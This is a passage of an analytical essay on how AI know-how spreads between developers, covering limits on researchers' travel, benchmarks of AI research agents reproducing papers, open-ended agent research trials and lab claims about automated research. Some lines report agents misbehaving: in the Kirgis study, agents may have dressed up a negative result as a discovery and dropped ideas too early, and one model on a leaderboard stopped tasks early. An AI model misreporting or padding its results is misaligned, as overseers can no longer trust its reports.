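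Falcon also shows how easily a sponsor can lose know-how. Guilherme Penedo, first author on the paper about Falcon's web data, later joined Hugging Face and was first author on the FineWeb paper. There he used skills that Abu Dhabi had helped pay for to help build a dataset that anyone, including the Swiss team, can download.

### Controls on people

Governments have long treated skilled people as a way to move technology. A Japanese purchasing agent of the 1860s advised his government to bring home a "live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, with each actual machine. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States funded programmes to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from working for other countries, but Dennis describes reports that Iran brought one in to teach people how to make specialised detonator parts.

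China has reportedly begun to restrict the movement of its AI experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared these experts might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel freely because the company's parent, High-Flyer, was holding their passports. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear how many people the limits affect.

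Such limits may protect undisclosed results and make it harder for foreign companies to recruit. They also disadvantage China, because researchers who can't travel miss informal conversations they might learn from. The limits don't stop the spread of what DeepSeek publishes.

The United States restricts some kinds of help rather than travel. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, which led some engineers to leave jobs there. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. But the rules exempt published research, which covers much of what a newcomer needs to train a model. Rules about technology are also hard to apply to a person's general judgement.

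### How much time know-how buys

Withholding knowledge seems to delay other AI developers by months. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have taken about six months (range 1 to 18) to find equivalent results. He also thought OpenAI and DeepMind had slowed diffusion by delaying the publication of GPT-3 by four months and Gopher by nine. These are rough estimates from a time when few companies were looking for the same results, and rivals would probably rediscover such results faster today.

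Cottier thought governments should focus on compute because it mattered most and was the easiest input to control. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, whereas a government can't withdraw a paper from circulation or make engineers forget it. The dominance of compute at the frontier supports this advice. But Apertus is a reason not to focus on compute alone, since a state with enough chips may still produce a much weaker model than an experienced company would.

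Both barriers slow states that want to build their own models, though the know-how barrier may shrink if AI research agents can supply missing skills. Most small groups would not build a frontier model in any case and depend on what other developers release. If a few companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, that would probably delay these groups more than any limit on the movement of engineers.

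## AI research agents and unwritten know-how

A state or company that lacks experienced engineers may be able to get some of their skill from an AI research agent. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can write code, run experiments, read the results and choose the next step, for hours or days at a time.

How much an agent helps depends on what the outsider lacks. Agents can supply ordinary engineering skill most easily, for example by repairing a broken software installation or setting up a public training framework. They can also recover some undisclosed settings by trial and error. If a paper omits five settings, each with four plausible values, and the settings don't affect one another, a developer can start from one guess and change one setting at a time. That takes 16 runs instead of 1,024. An agent could launch these overnight, or run a whole scaling ladder.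 (Real settings often do interact, so the true number is usually higher.)

Even when an AI agent does the research, someone has to pay for the experiments. At $2 per chip-hour, testing one idea on the six smallest models of Microsoft AI's ladder would cost about $62,000. An agent can lower that cost by speeding up the code, but can't eliminate it. Small experiments can also miss a problem, as they did with Microsoft AI's STEM-heavy data mixture.

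### Copying published research

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine learning papers without seeing the authors' code. They ran each agent's program on a fresh machine, and a language model checked the code and results against a list of requirements. The 20 lists, written with the papers' authors, had 8,316 requirements in all. The best agent in the main test, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent.

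The researchers also hired people who had doctorates in machine learning or were studying for them. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1 model. The model was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

Starace and colleagues gave the agents clarifications from each paper's authors, which supplied some details that an ordinary reader has to guess. An agent with only the paper would probably have done worse. Repeating the test without the clarifications would show how well agents can work out the missing details themselves.

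Scores have risen a lot since then, at least on an easier version of the test in which a judge reads the code without running it. On that version o1 scored 43.4 per cent in 2025. In August 2026 Alibaba's model team, Qwen, published these scores, along with results from MLS-Bench-Lite, which tests whether an agent can improve a machine learning method instead of copying one:

| Model | PaperBench, code only | MLS-Bench-Lite |
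|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 | 46.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 | 49.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 | 31.7 |

The PaperBench column doesn't mean that agents can now reproduce nine papers out of ten. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions of the test. By their fitted line, 93 per cent would correspond to about 47 per cent on the full test, though applying that line to a model much stronger than o1 is little better than a guess. They also warned that later models might have seen the papers' original code in training. Qwen used a different judge from OpenAI's, so even the comparison with o1 is loose.

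The models also rank differently in the two columns. Qwen3.8-Max did best at copying a method but came fourth out of five at improving one, which suggests that a model that follows published methods well won't necessarily be good at finding better ones.

Agents do less well with unfamiliar tools. *PaperBenchX* (2026), a benchmark published in October by UniPat AI, has 93 tasks from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, most of which need specialist simulation software. The best agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, earned 59 per cent of the available credit on average but fully reproduced only 13 results. For 71 of the 93 tasks, none of the ten agents fully reproduced the result. The agents often built and ran much of the simulation but failed to show that its output supported the paper's claim. An agent working with a new chip or an unusual architecture may have similar trouble, because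 it will have seen little code for either.

### Improving a fixed score

Agents have done best when a program can score every attempt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such cases. In one, the company Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat a human record at training a small language model quickly. In another, Anthropic reports that a team of agents outperformed people at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed time to post-train small models for question-answering tests. According to its leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

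Much of frontier development works this way. Microsoft AI's engineers could measure whether a new kernel sped up each training step and whether an architecture change lowered the loss. An agent could plausibly take over much of that work. But people had already chosen what to measure, including how much weight to give code compared with other languages.

### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens when an agent must decide for itself what counts as a good answer. They took research questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether a developer can control a language model's personality by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tables of data has become less accurate.

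Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. For each paper, an original author then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early ones.

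The agents gave up on those ideas too quickly. The one working on the alarm rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining time before the original deadline, about 110 hours, on a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. The other agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. By contrast, the Moscow physicist who helped the Glasgow group measure sapphire would keep trying for days after a poor reading. A developer needs the same kind of judgement about whether to persist when a published method fails on the first attempt, because it may only need different settings.

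Criticism from other AI systems didn't help much. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

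Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software in case the first set-up had limited the model's performance. The agent found a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small tests of different ideas, which left little money to test its best idea properly. It again made no original contribution.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and had already answered the same question in their own way. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have encouraged them to present a negative result as a discovery. Newer models may do better.

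It is also unclear how much frontier development depends on this kind of research. A follower trying to match last year's model can mostly work towards known targets, while a leader has to choose which untested ideas to try in a large training run, and a poor choice can waste millions of dollars.

### What the laboratories report

The laboratories have published more optimistic figures about their own work. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it "led", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Using AI raters is a reason for caution, because AI reviewers were too generous in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues. They mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and one outside AI reviewer recommended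 accepting early drafts.

Anthropic also reported a 52-fold speed-up on a training-code task in April 2026. The size of such a speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with. A training run at 20 per cent utilisation could become at most five times as fast by using its chips better, since utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent. Microsoft AI's engineers worked hard for gains of a few percentage points. Anthropic's result is still impressive, but a developer with well-tuned software shouldn't expect a speed-up close to that.

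OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. The company defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours still needed human intervention. In July, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, doesn't mention this. According to the card, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

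These figures come from companies that benefit when customers and investors think their agents are capable. The agents also worked with a leading laboratory's code, tools and staff, so a newcomer using the same model would probably get less from it.

### Turning skill into text

Language models may also help by writing down what experts know but don't explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics tutors. The records of tutoring sessions it used contained a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step method.

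Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these records and told it to work out how the experts decided what to say. They then showed its list of steps to people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, who wrote their own replies to new mistakes. Other novices got the experts' method, a different list from GPT-4o, or no guidance. There were between 85 and 99 people in each group. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and care:

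| Guidance | Experts' average lead over novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the records | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from the records but limited to three | 0.46 |
| The experts' own three-step method | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from the records with no limit | −0.09 |

With the best guidance, the novices scored about as well as the experts, although the uncertainty is large (from 0.78 points better to 0.61 worse). The examples of expert behaviour clearly mattered, since without them GPT-4o did no better than the experts' own method. The freedom to use more than three steps clearly mattered too.

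Most of the advantage of GPT-4o's list over the experts' method came from kinder replies, with no clear difference in usefulness. The list had separate steps for acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement, while the experts' method included encouragement as one of ten strategies a tutor could choose. The experts evidently did something important but gave it little weight when they explained their method, which is close to what Collins called unrecognised knowledge. One weakness is that GPT-4o graded replies that were based on its own advice, though Cho and colleagues report similar findings with other models.

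An AI developer could try the same thing with its engineers' messages, code reviews and experiment logs, but it would be harder. A tutor's reply is a sentence or two long and responds to a visible mistake, while an engineer may choose a data mixture months before anyone knows whether it was right. There are also far fewer large training runs than tutoring sessions to learn from.

Agents could also collect undocumented knowledge by interviewing staff. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that questions employees to reconstruct the meaning of an undocumented data table. It recovered the full description in 94.9 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence about skill, because other language models played the employees, and they passed on facts that someone in the simulated company could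 already state. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest that agents could read many laboratory notebooks and draft guides to common failures, which would preserve some of what articles leave out.

If AI research agents can turn tacit know-how into written but undisclosed knowledge, a company could train new staff faster and would lose less when an engineer left. But someone could also copy the written version in an afternoon, whereas previously a rival had to hire the engineer.

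### Levelling or widening

One prediction is that agents will let followers catch up with leaders, because followers will be able to rent skilled agents by the hour. Open-weight models make this more plausible, since no company can withdraw access to them. Qwen has released the weights for Qwen3.8-Max, which did almost as well at improving methods as Opus 4.8, the model that did the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues. At two bytes per parameter, its 2.4 trillion parameters would fill 60 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip per hour, those chips would cost about $120 an hour, and they could serve many agents at once.

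The opposite prediction is that agents will widen the gap. A leader's agents can learn from private code and years of recorded experiments, including failed ones, while a follower's agents learn mostly from published successes. Leaders can also withhold their best agents or restrict what customers do with them. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and that they were unable to test the company's strongest model.

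Even if everyone had the same agent, the effect would depend on what each developer lacked. Suppose a project needs both engineering and experiments, and agents cut the engineering to three days for everyone without changing the experiments:

| Developer | Engineering | Experiments | Total without agents | Total with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 33 days |
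| Beginners with as many chips as the leader | 300 days | 30 days | 330 days | 33 days |
| Skilled team with an eighth of the chips | 30 days | 240 days | 270 days | 243 days |

The beginners catch up completely. The skilled team with few chips gets faster, but it now takes more than seven times as long as the leader, up from four and a half times. The example favours the beginners by assuming that they choose their experiments as well as the leader does. The agents that abandoned six ideas in 14 hours couldn't have given them that judgement.

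The levelling prediction would gain support if inexperienced teams with large clusters began to match established developers that had similar compute and goals. Switzerland's Apertus project did not come close in 2025, so a much stronger successor built by a similar team with agents would support the prediction. Open agents matching closed ones at choosing research directions, and not only at copying papers, would also support it.

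A growing lag between the best closed and open models would support the prediction that the gap between leaders and followers will widen, especially if followers' access to chips had not worsened. So would longer delays before leaders release the agents they use themselves. The most direct test would be to give two copies of one agent the same research problem, but let only one read a developer's past experiments. Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose a related experiment, training one model only on what worked in a field and another also on what failed. If access to the failures makes a large difference, a leader's private records will be worth more as agents improve. If it makes little difference, followers can get most of the benefit from published work and an agent anyone can download.
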